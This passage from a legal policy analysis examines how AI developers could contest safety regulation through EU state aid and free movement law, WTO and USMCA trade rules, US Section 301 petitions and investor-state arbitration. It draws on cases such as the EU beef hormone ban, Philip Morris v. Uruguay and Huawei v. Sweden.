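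Free movement claims suit a restricted company better than state aid claims because they concern the burden on the claimant, but they can also fail. The High Court in London had dismissed Eventech's free movement arguments, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Wahl delivered on 24 September 2014* (Wahl, 2014). If a member state limited foreign AI services to protect a national developer, a competitor could cite the Barcelona ruling to challenge the limit. A government that cited safety would have a legitimate aim but would need some evidence that the limit reduced the danger. An American developer would need a subsidiary in the EU to claim freedom of establishment.

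### Open-source models and small firms under the AI Act

The AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for the businesses that build on their models. A developer of a closed model that called this a subsidy to its open-source rivals would have trouble showing any use of state resources, because governments do not pay for the documents or earn anything from them.

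The developer would also have to show that the exemption is attributable to a member state. The closest comparison is value added tax (VAT), which member states collect under an EU directive. Lexxion's *Deviations from the EU’s VAT Rules May Constitute State Aid* explains that exemptions the directive requires are not attributable to member states, but wider national exemptions are. In July 2026 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian exemption for services that banks, insurers and pension funds supply to one another, according to CMS's *CJEU rules Austrian VAT exemption for services between banking, insurance and pension*. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Tax Alert* reports that the exemption was attributable to Austria, because the directive gave no basis for it, and counted as state aid.

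A court would probably also reject the claim on attribution, because EU legislators wrote the open-source exemption and no member state can withhold it. Selectivity is also doubtful, because anyone can inspect a published model, so its users need the documents less, and the exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk.

The Act's help for small firms is easier to describe as selective, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Some of this help also costs public money. National authorities must run "regulatory sandboxes", supervised programmes for testing new AI systems, and generally admit small firms free of charge. But the Act requires the free places, so a challenger would again have trouble attributing the aid to the national government. If a government also chose to waive the charge for a large domestic developer, that decision would be attributable to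 it.

### A national exemption and public computing

Suppose a member state uses its discretion under the AI Act to require a yearly security audit that costs €2 million and to exempt small developers. The exemption is attributable to the state and saves each small developer €2 million a year. If developers hire private auditors, the state loses nothing and the claim fails, as in *PreussenElektra*. If a public agency charges for the audits but audits small developers for free, the state gives up income and may be granting aid. The distinction makes little economic sense, because small developers save the same amount either way, but a government can use it when designing an exemption.

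Subsidised computing is the most likely of these measures to count as aid. If a government lets a chosen developer use €30 million worth of time on a public supercomputer for €5 million, the developer gains €25 million at the state's expense. Lexxion's *Non-Commercial Public Infrastructure* contrasts the bus lanes with an airport runway at Leipzig-Halle, whose public funding the EU courts treated as aid. A supercomputer that companies rent for commercial work looks more like the runway, though the government might compare it to a bus lane.

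A government could avoid the problem by charging every user the market price. It could also ask the Commission to approve the discount as support for research. Small grants, generally up to €300,000 per company over three years, need no approval. Money that EU institutions award directly, without any national discretion, falls outside the state aid rules.

| Measure | State resources | Attributable to a member state | Likely result |
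|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act exemption for open-source models | No | No | Not aid |
| Free sandbox places that the AI Act requires | Yes | Probably not | Probably not aid |
| National exemption from a private audit | No | Yes | Not aid |
| National exemption from a public audit fee | Probably | Yes | Aid if selective |
| Cheap public computing for chosen developers | Yes | Yes | Aid, which the Commission may approve |

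### What a successful claim would change

A restricted company that proves state aid usually gets a remedy against its rival. If the Commission does not approve unlawful aid, it can order the state to recover the aid. In 2024, the Court of Justice upheld an order that Ireland recover about €13 billion from Apple. In the audit example, small developers might have to pay the fees they had avoided, but the large developer would still need its own audit. If Eventech had won on state aid, London could have complied by removing black cabs from the bus lanes.

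The same problem arises in tax cases. A taxpayer cannot avoid paying a tax by arguing that someone else's exemption is unlawful aid, according to a judgment quoted in Lexxion's *Has an Economic Myth Become a Legal Fact?*. State aid law covers the tax itself only if the tax finances the aid and forms an integral part of it. A tax meets this test only if the law reserves its revenue for the aid and the amount collected directly affects the amount of aid.

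A levy on frontier developers could meet that test. If a government charged each of them €10 million a year and had to spend the proceeds on computing for local start-ups, a developer could claim its money back if the government had not notified the scheme. The developer could not do so if the levy went into the general budget and the start-ups received a separate grant.

The Court of Justice made a related exception in *Laboratoires Boiron* (2006). France taxed drug makers that sold directly to pharmacies but not the wholesalers that competed with them. The Court allowed a drug maker to seek repayment because the unequal tax was itself the alleged aid. A developer could use this ruling against a tax designed to burden only its kind of business, but would struggle to extend it to a duty to test models or report incidents.

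A large developer might still bring a state aid claim to make its rivals bear the same costs, or to pressure legislators. If the government lost, it could restore equal treatment by ending the duty for everyone or by extending it to small developers, in which case the lawsuit would have broadened the safety rule.

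## Trade law and trade pressure against precautionary rules

A developer that objects to a foreign safety rule can ask its own government to challenge the rule as a barrier to trade. World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings leave governments considerable room to regulate if they study the risk and do not favour domestic products. Governments that lost have often kept their rules. Tariff threats can work much faster than WTO cases. In 2025 Canada withdrew a tax on large technology companies under American pressure, but similar threats have not stopped the EU from fining American platforms.

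### How a company gets its government to act

Only governments can bring WTO cases, so if OpenAI wanted to challenge the AI Act at the WTO, American officials would decide what to argue and when to settle. A company can help pay a government's legal costs, as British American Tobacco did for Ukraine and Honduras when they challenged Australia's plain cigarette packaging, although Ukraine exported no tobacco to Australia.

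The company receives no compensation if its government wins. The losing state is supposed to change its rule. If it does not, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods, up to a value that WTO arbitrators set.

American companies can also use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Under the U.S. Code's *Initiation of investigations*, any interested person can petition the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which has 45 days to decide whether to investigate and must publish its reasons if it refuses. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) explains that USTR can impose tariffs if it finds that a foreign practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce. A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any treaty, so a petition can succeed where a WTO claim would fail.

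Two investment firms, Greenoaks and Altimeter, tried this route in January 2026. Their *Petition for Relief Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) accused South Korea of persecuting Coupang, an American company that runs Korea's largest online shop, after a data breach. The firms held more than $1.5 billion of Coupang's shares and asked for tariffs on Korean goods. They said the breach was limited to about 3,000 downloaded accounts, but Coupang had earlier announced that about 33.7 million accounts were exposed.

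The Korean outlet Financial News (2026) reported that the firms withdrew the petition on 9 March because USTR planned broader investigations. The investigations USTR opened that week concerned factory overcapacity and forced labour. The Congressional Research Service's list of investigations up to October includes none into Korea's treatment of technology companies. In August the Office of Senator Moreno (2026) published a letter asking USTR to act on Coupang. A petition can bring political attention to a company's complaint, but USTR chooses which complaints to pursue.

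### The ban on hormone-treated beef

From 1989 the European Community, which later became part of the EU, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, whether it was imported or produced by its own farmers. Farmers in the United States and Canada used the hormones widely, and both countries complained to the WTO in 1996. Like many proposed rules on AI, the ban was precautionary. Regulators feared that the meat could cause cancer, but nobody had shown that it did.

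The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, ruled against the Community's ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle in January 1998. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires governments to base measures in these areas on a risk assessment. According to ASIL's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, the judges found no rational relationship between the ban and the assessments behind it. The Community's studies showed that hormones can cause cancer but did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert estimated that the meat would give breast cancer to one woman in a million, but the judges gave this little weight because he had not researched the question himself.

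The ruling left regulators more freedom than the result suggests. A government does not have to quantify the risk or show that it exceeds a minimum level, and it may follow a respected minority of scientists. It may also consider misuse. The Community had argued that farmers might give their cattle excessive doses, but it had never assessed how likely this was. The agreement does not cover AI, but a government that restricts a model because criminals might misuse it would be better able to defend the restriction if it had tested how much the model helps them.

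The Community did not lift the ban by the May 1999 deadline. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year, but the arbitrators allowed only $116.8 million. They allowed Canada C$11.3 million. The United States then imposed 100% duties on European products worth $116.8 million a year, according to USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. The products included Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard, whose makers had nothing to do with the beef ban.

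In 2003 the EU adopted a revised ban, citing new studies, and argued that the sanctions should end. In 2008 the Appellate Body reversed a lower panel's findings against both the ban and the sanctions, InforMEA reports, and told the parties to settle their disagreement in new proceedings. One reason for the reversal was that the panel had consulted two experts who had helped write international assessments that the EU disputed.

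Under a 2009 deal between the governments, the EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the United States phased out its duties. The quota rose from 20,000 to 45,000 tonnes a year. American ranchers could sell more beef, but only if they raised some cattle without hormones. The EU had lost the main case but kept its ban in exchange for a concession that was very small for an economy of its size.

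### Delayed approvals and plain packaging

The EU also lost a case about genetically modified crops, mainly because it acted too slowly. From 1999 it approved no new modified crops for several years while member states waited for stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that this moratorium had caused "undue delay", and that six member states had banned particular crops without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

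The EU had resumed approvals in 2004, before the ruling against its delays, and it settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. In 2015 it allowed member states to ban the growing of modified crops on grounds such as land use, which gave opponents of the crops a more secure legal basis for national bans.

A licence for frontier models could draw a similar complaint if officials left applications unanswered while legislators debated new rules. The food safety agreement would not apply, but the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also requires governments to complete mandatory product checks as quickly as possible. A government could reduce the risk of a complaint by setting a deadline for each decision and extending it only for stated reasons, such as a dangerous test result that needs more study.

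Australia's plain packaging law gives regulators a more encouraging precedent. From December 2012, cigarettes had to be sold in drab packs with large health warnings and no logos. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia argued that the law restricted trade more than necessary and unjustifiably interfered with trademarks. A panel rejected their claims in 2018, and the Appellate Body upheld its decision in June 2020.

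The complainants had to identify an alternative that would restrict trade less and protect health equally well. They suggested higher taxes, a minimum smoking age of 21, more public information campaigns and advance vetting of packs. The panel found that none would achieve as much as the packaging law within Australia's wider tobacco policy. The Appellate Body thought the panel had made mistakes about some of these alternatives, but that the mistakes did not change the outcome.

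Everyone in the Australian case accepted that smoking kills, so the dispute was only about whether plain packaging would reduce smoking. A government defending a rule on catastrophic AI risk would also have to prove that the danger exists. But the ruling shows that a state can use several measures against the same harm, and that a challenger cannot defeat one of them just by recommending another.

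### Whether a hosted model is a good or a service

The trade law tests for a frontier model rule would depend on what developers sell. A robot or phone with a built-in model is clearly a good, so the rules on technical barriers to trade apply to it. A customer in Paris who sends a question to a server in Texas and receives an answer seems to be buying a service, which would fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Downloaded model weights are harder to classify because they resemble software on a disc, which is a good, but no physical object crosses the border.

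WTO members have never settled how to treat downloads. In 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which let them postpone the question. That agreement lapsed at the end of March 2026 after Brazil and Turkey blocked its renewal, as Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran notes in Policy Options (2026). Some members have promised each other that they will continue it.

Even if hosted models are services, the main GATS duties on market access and equal treatment apply only to the types of service that each country listed, mostly in the 1990s. Those lists don't mention large language models, so a complainant would rely on a broader category such as data processing. In 2009 the Appellate Body read China's commitment on distributing sound recordings to include music sent over the internet, because such general terms can cover later technology. Given that ruling, a government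 would have some difficulty arguing that data processing excludes language models.

A single law can also be subject to both sets of rules. The EU notified the draft AI Act to the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade in 2021, which suggests it expected this to be true of at least part of the Act.

### The tests for goods

Suppose the EU required any household robot with a frontier model to pass a safety test in a European laboratory. Under the agreement on technical barriers, the test must not treat imported robots worse than similar European ones. It may still burden foreign companies more if the extra burden results entirely from a legitimate distinction, such as one between more and less dangerous models. A threshold based on computing power might therefore be lawful even if most of the models above it were American, provided that the EU applied it to European models too and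 could show that it was a reasonable measure of danger.

The test must also restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate aim. The agreement lists national security and human safety among these aims and requires judges to consider how serious the consequences would be if the rule failed to achieve its aim. This helps a government that wants to prevent mass casualties, because a weaker rule could have terrible results. Unlike the food safety agreement, this agreement does not require a formal risk assessment, but it lists scientific and technical information as a consideration.

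The EU's requirement to use a European laboratory would be easier to challenge than the test itself, because governments must accept foreign test results whenever possible if the foreign procedures are equally reliable. Governments must also normally base their rules on relevant international standards. Few detailed international standards exist for testing a model's catastrophic risks, so regulators have more freedom for now. If governments later agreed on such standards, a country that wanted stricter tests would have to explain why the agreed ones were ineffective or inappropriate for its aim.

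### The tests for services

Suppose the EU ordered an American developer to stop serving a hosted model to European customers. If the EU's commitments cover the service, the EU cannot cap the number of suppliers. In Antigua's case against the United States, the Appellate Body held in 2005 that a ban on online gambling amounted to a cap of zero. An order based on failed safety tests would be easier to defend as a quality requirement, because the developer could fix the problem and resume service.

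The United States could also complain of unequal treatment if comparable European models stayed on sale. The rules are stricter for services than for goods. In a 2016 case about Argentina's financial rules, the Appellate Body said that judges should not consider a measure's purpose when deciding whether it treats foreign services worse. A government has to justify the difference under one of the agreement's exceptions, and it bears the burden of proof.

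GATS has exceptions for measures necessary to maintain public order and to protect human life or health. The public order exception applies only when there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A model that guides amateurs through making a biological weapon would probably pose such a threat, and the exception for human life fits even better. The government would still need to show that its measure was necessary, and the complainant could suggest alternatives, such as blocking dangerous questions.

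The government must also apply the measure fairly. The United States persuaded the Appellate Body that its gambling ban was necessary to protect public morals and order, but it lost because it had not shown that a law on horse racing also barred American companies from taking bets online. A government that withdrew a foreign model but left an equally dangerous domestic one on sale would probably lose for the same reason.

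The security exception is narrow, though a government that fears cyberattacks or loss of control might want to invoke it. It lets a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel held that judges can decide for themselves whether such an emergency exists. A terrorist threat or a general fear of advanced AI might not qualify, so a government would be safer relying mainly on the exception for protecting human life.

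### Enforcement without an appeals body

The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body since 2017, accusing it of exceeding its powers. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the ruling then has no binding effect because nobody can decide the appeal. The United States did this in October 2020 after a panel ruled against its Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods.

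The EU, China, Japan and other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. If the United States won a panel ruling against the AI Act, the EU could appeal and leave the case unresolved unless both sides accepted some other procedure. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate when an opponent blocks a ruling this way, and the United States can do the same under Section 301.

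Even a final ruling may have little effect when a small country wins. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate against $21 million of American trade a year over the gambling ban, and the United States still did not open its market. A developer based in a small country would have little reason to lobby for a WTO case against a large country's rule.

### Source code and model audits

Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which came into force in 2020, bears more directly on AI audits than anything at the WTO. It bars member countries from requiring access to the source code of software owned by someone from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software. But the official text in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* allows a regulator or court to demand the code for "a specific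 investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

Critics read the exception narrowly. Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, argues that regulators may be unable to justify an investigation until someone has been harmed, because they often need the code to find the problem. Rahimian Bajgiran likewise argues that Canada could not audit companies' algorithms on a regular schedule. CTA, an American consumer technology trade association, wants to keep the clause.

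The critics' reading is plausible but not certain, because the exception includes the words "inspection" and "examination", which regulators often use for routine visits. A Canadian agency that examined one named model each year could argue that every visit was a specific examination. A law that made all developers hand over their code before release, with no particular examination in progress, would be much harder to defend. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from the compliance group ICPA, found no completed panel ruling under the digital trade chapter, so the question remains open.

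Most frontier model audits may not need source code. An auditor can query a model through its ordinary interface, read internal test results and interview staff. Model weights are not source code in the usual sense, because nobody writes them line by line. ICPA notes that the agreement does not expressly mention weights. A developer could argue that the weights contain an algorithm, but the clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code.

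An Illinois-style audit in Canada would therefore probably be lawful if the auditor saw only documents about how a developer follows its safety framework. Giving the auditor source code as well would be a problem, because the exception provides for access by a regulatory body and the auditor is a private company. Canada could have a public agency obtain the code and hire the auditor to examine it under the agency's supervision. The Illinois audit doesn't raise this issue for American developers, because the clause protects only software owned by people or companies from another member country.

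The agreement also has general exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life. Its security exception is broader than the one in GATS because it lets a member take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security, without limiting them to listed emergencies. But a government that used this exception to justify routine audits would encourage its partners to use it to justify almost any measure.

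In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a proposed rule in the WTO negotiations on electronic commerce that would have restricted governments from requiring companies to disclose source code. It wanted Congress to have room to regulate technology companies.

### The 2026 review of the agreement

The USMCA required its three member countries to review it on 1 July 2026 and decide whether to extend it for 16 years. According to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026), the United States refused to renew the agreement in its current form, but it remains in force. The countries must now review it every year, and it will expire in 2036 unless all three agree to extend it.

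CCIA, a technology trade association, asked for the review to add an AI annex that would stop governments from making developers disclose how their systems work, including their weights, before selling them. Rahimian Bajgiran treats this as an American negotiating position, partly because USTR had taken up CCIA's complaints about Canadian cloud policy. But ICPA had found no official proposal on weights by July. USTR's *Joint Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer and Mexican Secretary of Economy* (2026) does not include source code in its list of topics for that month's talks with Mexico.

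The digital trade chapter was unchanged in mid-October. Canada had suspended its talks with Washington in August, mainly over trade terms and protection for the French language and Canadian culture, and Mexico had no date for its next round. Canada consulted the public from July to September about AI transparency, including ways to track serious incidents. The agreement leaves Canada free to require incident reports, since they would not normally need to include source code. An annex like the one CCIA wants would be a bigger obstacle to any later duty to let regulators inspect models.

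### Canada's digital services tax

Canada's digital services tax shows that trade pressure can work faster than litigation. The tax, enacted in 2024, was set at 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, retroactive to 2022. Most of the companies that would have paid it were American. The Biden administration began a formal dispute under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement in August 2024, but the case never reached a panel.

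On 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off all trade talks with Canada because of its digital services tax, three days before the first payments were due. Canada announced on 29 June that it would withdraw the tax, and Parliament completed the repeal in March 2026.

| Rule | Start of the challenge | Result | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU beef hormone ban | WTO complaint, 1996 | EU lost in 1998; deal in 2009 | Kept, in revised form |
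| EU halt on biotech approvals | WTO complaint, 2003 | EU lost in 2006 | Approvals had resumed in 2004 |
| Australian plain packaging | WTO complaint, 2012 | Australia won in 2020 | Kept |
| Canadian digital services tax | Formal US complaint, 2024; talks broken off, June 2025 | No ruling | Withdrawn two days after talks ended |

Canada was unusually exposed to American pressure because about three-quarters of its exports go to the United States. A tax is also easier to give up than a safety rule, because a government can raise the revenue elsewhere. In June 2026, Canada announced that it would reduce what foreign streaming services must pay towards Canadian programmes, but it refused American demands about making those programmes easy to find. The talks then collapsed, and Prime Minister Mark Carney told Parliament in September that he would not bring the tax back.

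Trade pressure has been less effective elsewhere. USTR investigated digital taxes in 11 jurisdictions in 2019 and 2020 and prepared tariffs, but suspended them to allow negotiations, which later stalled. France and the United Kingdom still had their taxes years later.

### American pressure on EU digital rules

The EU has a far larger economy than Canada, and its platform laws matter more to American companies than Canada's tax did. The main two are the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can favour their own products. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, USTR threatened "fees or restrictions on foreign services". It named European companies such as DHL, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, according to TechInformed. The Commission answered that its rules apply equally to all companies.

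US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in April 2026 that the US and EU were discussing the DMA, as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that favours retaliation. In June Trump threatened 100% tariffs on EU countries that planned new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July members of Congress asked for a Section 301 investigation of both EU platform laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

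On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day, Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The investigation does not appear in the Congressional Research Service's list of Section 301 cases, which runs to October. In late November USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, but that case concerned manufacturing practices (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The public can comment on the proposal until 5 January 2027.

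The threat is still credible. In July 2026, the United States imposed a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods after investigating Brazil over digital trade, electronic payments and several other matters. Such tariffs mostly hurt exporters with no connection to technology, who may then lobby their own governments for concessions.

### What the EU changed

The EU has made some concessions on digital policy. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a long-term budget without a digital levy it had been considering. In a joint statement with the United States that August, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce fees for internet companies that send large amounts of traffic over telecoms networks. The following month it delayed a €2.95 billion fine on Google's advertising business, reportedly because its trade commissioner was worried about tariffs, but imposed the fine within days. Trade pressure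 probably explains much of the timing of all three decisions, although the levy and the network fees also had opponents within Europe.

The EU then amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Trade pressure is a weaker explanation for this delay, although American officials had criticised the Act. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a delay in July 2025. In his 2024 report on Europe's economy, Mario Draghi had also blamed complicated regulation for holding back European technology companies.

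The Omnibus did not suspend the duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has since begun to enforce them. These duties fall mostly on American companies, so they would have been an obvious target if American pressure had been the main cause.

The think tank ITIF complained in July 2026 that the EU's general approach to American companies had not changed. ITIF was arguing for retaliation, so it had a reason to play down concessions, but the fines on X and Google support its view. American pressure seems to have discouraged new European charges on technology companies more than it has weakened existing rules.

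Three American states have adopted safety duties similar to the AI Act's for the same developers, which would also make it harder for the United States to present the duties themselves as discrimination against American companies. It could still object that European fines are excessive or that a withdrawal order is unfair.

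## Investor claims against states: Philip Morris and Huawei

Under an investment treaty, a company can claim compensation from a foreign government without persuading its own government to start a trade dispute. Claims over safety rules have had mixed results. Philip Morris lost two cases about cigarette packaging, and Huawei's claim over its exclusion from Swedish 5G networks appears to be undecided. Germany kept its nuclear phase-out but paid energy companies €2.4 billion. Nobody appears to have filed or threatened a treaty claim over an AI safety rule, although some arbitrations stay secret.

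### How a treaty claim works

In most investment treaties, two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Each government usually consents to arbitration in advance, so an investor can start a case without asking its permission. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Typically each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two arbitrators or ICSID choose a third to preside.

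The claimant must be an investor from the other treaty country and have an investment in the host state. Treaties define investments broadly. The Switzerland-Uruguay treaty, for example, covers "every kind of assets", including shares and trademarks.

A state may not expropriate an investment without compensation. A rule that destroys most of an investment's value can count as indirect expropriation, even if the investor remains the owner. The state must also give investors "fair and equitable treatment", which rules out arbitrary conduct and can protect expectations based on specific official promises. Most treaties also forbid states from treating foreign investors worse than comparable local ones.

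An investor can ask a tribunal to order a state to withdraw a rule, as Philip Morris did in its case against Uruguay. But the ICSID Convention only requires courts in member countries to enforce the financial part of an award, so investors mainly seek money. Those courts can be far from the dispute. Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute* reports that a federal judge in Washington enforced an award against Spain in a case that a Japanese company had begun.

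### Philip Morris v. Uruguay

In 2008 Uruguay's health ministry limited each cigarette brand to a single variety. Abal, Philip Morris's local subsidiary, could keep selling Marlboro Red but had to drop Marlboro Gold, Blue and Fresh Mint. The government had already banned words such as "light" and feared that smokers now took paler colours as a sign of a safer cigarette. A 2009 decree increased the size of health warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of each pack.

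Abal and two Swiss companies in the Philip Morris group began arbitration in February 2010. They asked the tribunal to order Uruguay to withdraw the rules or pay at least $22.3 million. ICSID's *Award* (2016) sets out their five main claims, all of which failed.

| Claim | Philip Morris's argument | Tribunal's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expropriation | The rules destroyed the value of seven product varieties and weakened the remaining brands | The business kept enough value, and the rules were a valid public health measure |
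| Unfair treatment | The rules were arbitrary and defeated its expectations | The rules were reasonable, and Uruguay had promised nothing |
| Unreasonable impairment | The rules stopped it from using its brands | Rejected for the same reasons |
| Broken commitments | Registering a trademark committed Uruguay to letting the owner use it | Registration is not a commitment of that kind |
| Denial of justice | Uruguay's courts contradicted each other and left it without a remedy | The result was unusual but not serious enough |

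Philip Morris's expropriation claim resembled xAI's takings claim against California's training data law. The tribunal accepted that trademarks are property, but held that they only let an owner stop others from using a mark and do not guarantee the owner a right to use it free of regulation. Philip Morris asked the tribunal to treat each lost variety as a separate investment. The tribunal instead assessed Abal's business as a whole, which had become more profitable since 2011, and held that a partial loss of profit is not expropriation.

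The tribunal also relied on the police powers doctrine. Under this rule of customary international law, a state owes an investor no compensation for a harmful measure if it protects the public, is taken in good faith, does not discriminate and is proportionate. The tribunal cited two earlier cases, *Methanex v. United States* (2005) and *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), in which the doctrine covered complete bans on a fuel additive and a pesticide. A government that took a dangerous AI model off the market could cite the same cases.

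### The evidence Uruguay needed

Uruguay had done no detailed research on the likely effects of its single-variety rule, and few records survived of the meetings where officials discussed it. The tribunal called the rule a "bright idea" but still found it reasonable, because Uruguay could rely on the evidence in the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty and guidelines that misleading packaging was a problem, without repeating that work.

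The arbitrators asked whether each measure was reasonable when Uruguay adopted it and did not require proof that it had worked. Smoking had declined, but nobody could separate the effects of these rules from those of tobacco taxes and other policies. The tribunal accepted that the government could have required warnings covering 60% or 75% of the pack instead of 80%, but reasoned that the government had to set some limit and that arbitrators should give governments "great deference" on public health.

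The companies could have expected the rules to stay the same only if Uruguay had made them a specific promise. The tribunal added that fair treatment does not mean that "nothing should be done by the host State for the first time".

One of the three arbitrators, Gary Born, dissented on two points. In *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion*, Born (2016) argued that the single-variety rule was arbitrary and disproportionate. No other country had adopted one, and the tobacco treaty did not require it. The majority accepted that the rule might cover too much or too little, since a company could still sell a similar cigarette under a new brand name. But it thought such flaws were unsurprising in a new kind of regulation.

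Born also thought that Uruguay's courts had denied Abal justice. The Supreme Court upheld the tobacco law on the understanding that it did not let the ministry require warnings larger than 50%. A separate administrative court then read the same law as allowing 80%. Abal therefore lost both cases and had nowhere to argue that the law, as the second court read it, was unconstitutional. Born stressed that he was not questioning a state's power to protect health.

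His objection to novelty could matter for AI, because many safety rules will be the first of their kind, no treaty like the one on tobacco supports them, and experts dispute the danger. A government could strengthen its case by testing models before it acts and by quoting the developers' own warnings. Philip Morris never argued that "light" cigarettes were safer, and a developer that has publicly warned of catastrophic risk would struggle to call a government's concern irrational.

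The case took more than six years. Together, the two sides spent $27.2 million on it, more than the companies had claimed in damages. The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay all of the tribunal's and ICSID's fees and $7 million towards Uruguay's costs, which left Uruguay to pay around $3 million. Uruguay kept both rules and later introduced plain packaging.

### Why the claim against Australia failed

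Philip Morris challenged Australia's plain packaging law under a 1993 treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. The tribunal never decided whether the law breached the treaty. Australia later won on the substance in a separate case that other governments brought at the World Trade Organization.

The problem was that Philip Morris reorganised its business after Australia announced the policy. The prime minister made the announcement on 29 April 2010. Dorsey & Whitney's *Philip Morris Asia Ltd HK v Commonwealth Australia* (2016) notes that Philip Morris's Hong Kong company acquired the shares in its Australian business on 23 February 2011, which gave it apparent standing under the treaty. It served its claim on 21 November 2011, the day Australia enacted the law, according to IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights*.

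In December 2015 the tribunal held that this was an abuse of rights, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Tribunal Publishes Redacted Version of Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2016) explains. An investor may arrange its companies to gain treaty protection against future disputes in general, but not to bring a claim over a particular measure once there is a "reasonable prospect" that the state will adopt it. Philip Morris said it had reorganised for tax and other business reasons, but it did not call the people who made the decision as witnesses. In the award, the tribunal also rejected the argument that elections and a minority government had made the law uncertain, because the government never withdrew its plan.

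A developer that wants treaty protection therefore has to arrange it early. If it moved its European business under a company in a country with stronger treaty protection after the European Commission proposed to withdraw its model, a tribunal would probably dismiss the claim. A move made years earlier, when AI regulation was only a general possibility, would be much safer.

### Huawei v. Sweden

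In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from new 5G networks. Operators that wanted the new frequencies could not install Huawei products and had to remove existing ones by January 2025, according to JURIST's *Sweden court upholds 5G sales ban against Chinese telecom giant Huawei* (2021). The regulator relied on assessments by the armed forces and the security service, which called China "one of the biggest threats against Sweden" (quoted in Silicon UK's *Swedish Appeals Court Upholds Huawei 5G Ban*).

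A Stockholm court upheld Sweden's 5G ban on Huawei in June 2021. The judge reasoned that only the security police and the military had a full picture of the threat, according to The Jordan Times' *Swedish court confirms Huawei 5G ban*. An appeals court agreed in 2022.

Huawei had already started an ICSID case in January 2022 under a treaty that China and Sweden signed in 1982. Tech Observer's *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to court over 5G ban* (2022) quotes the company's complaint that Sweden chose to "discriminate against Huawei" and harmed its investment there. Swedish television reported an initial claim of about 5.2 billion kronor (roughly $550 million at the time).

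ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023) summarises two early objections from Sweden. Sweden first argued that Huawei had no protected investment, because the treaty covered only investments that Chinese companies held directly, and Huawei owned its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company. Huawei answered that the treaty protects "every kind of asset" and does not exclude assets held through a foreign subsidiary.

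Sweden also objected that Huawei never had a right to take part in the 5G market. Operators needed a state licence to use the frequencies, and no supply contract could guarantee that the state would accept Huawei's equipment. Huawei replied that the ban had stopped its subsidiary from performing contracts with those operators and forced the removal of 3G and 4G equipment. The tribunal declined to decide these objections before the rest of the case and did not say how strong they were.

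Sweden's position on the merits is weaker than Uruguay's in one respect. Uruguay's rules applied to every tobacco company, but Sweden's named two Chinese suppliers, and one of their main competitors, Ericsson, is Swedish. Sweden can answer that Ericsson is not in a comparable position, because Chinese law can require Huawei to help China's intelligence services. The 1982 treaty has no exception for national security, so Sweden has to rely on police powers and the tribunal's deference.

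Tribunals sometimes accept only part of a state's security argument. In *CC/Devas v. India* (2016), India had cancelled a contract for satellite frequencies, partly to reserve them for the military. A majority of the tribunal accepted the security argument for 60% of the frequencies but held India liable for the rest. Huawei could similarly argue that Sweden should have banned only equipment in the most sensitive parts of a network.

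The tribunal held its main hearing in late 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set deadlines through June 2025 for final submissions. No award appears to have been published since.

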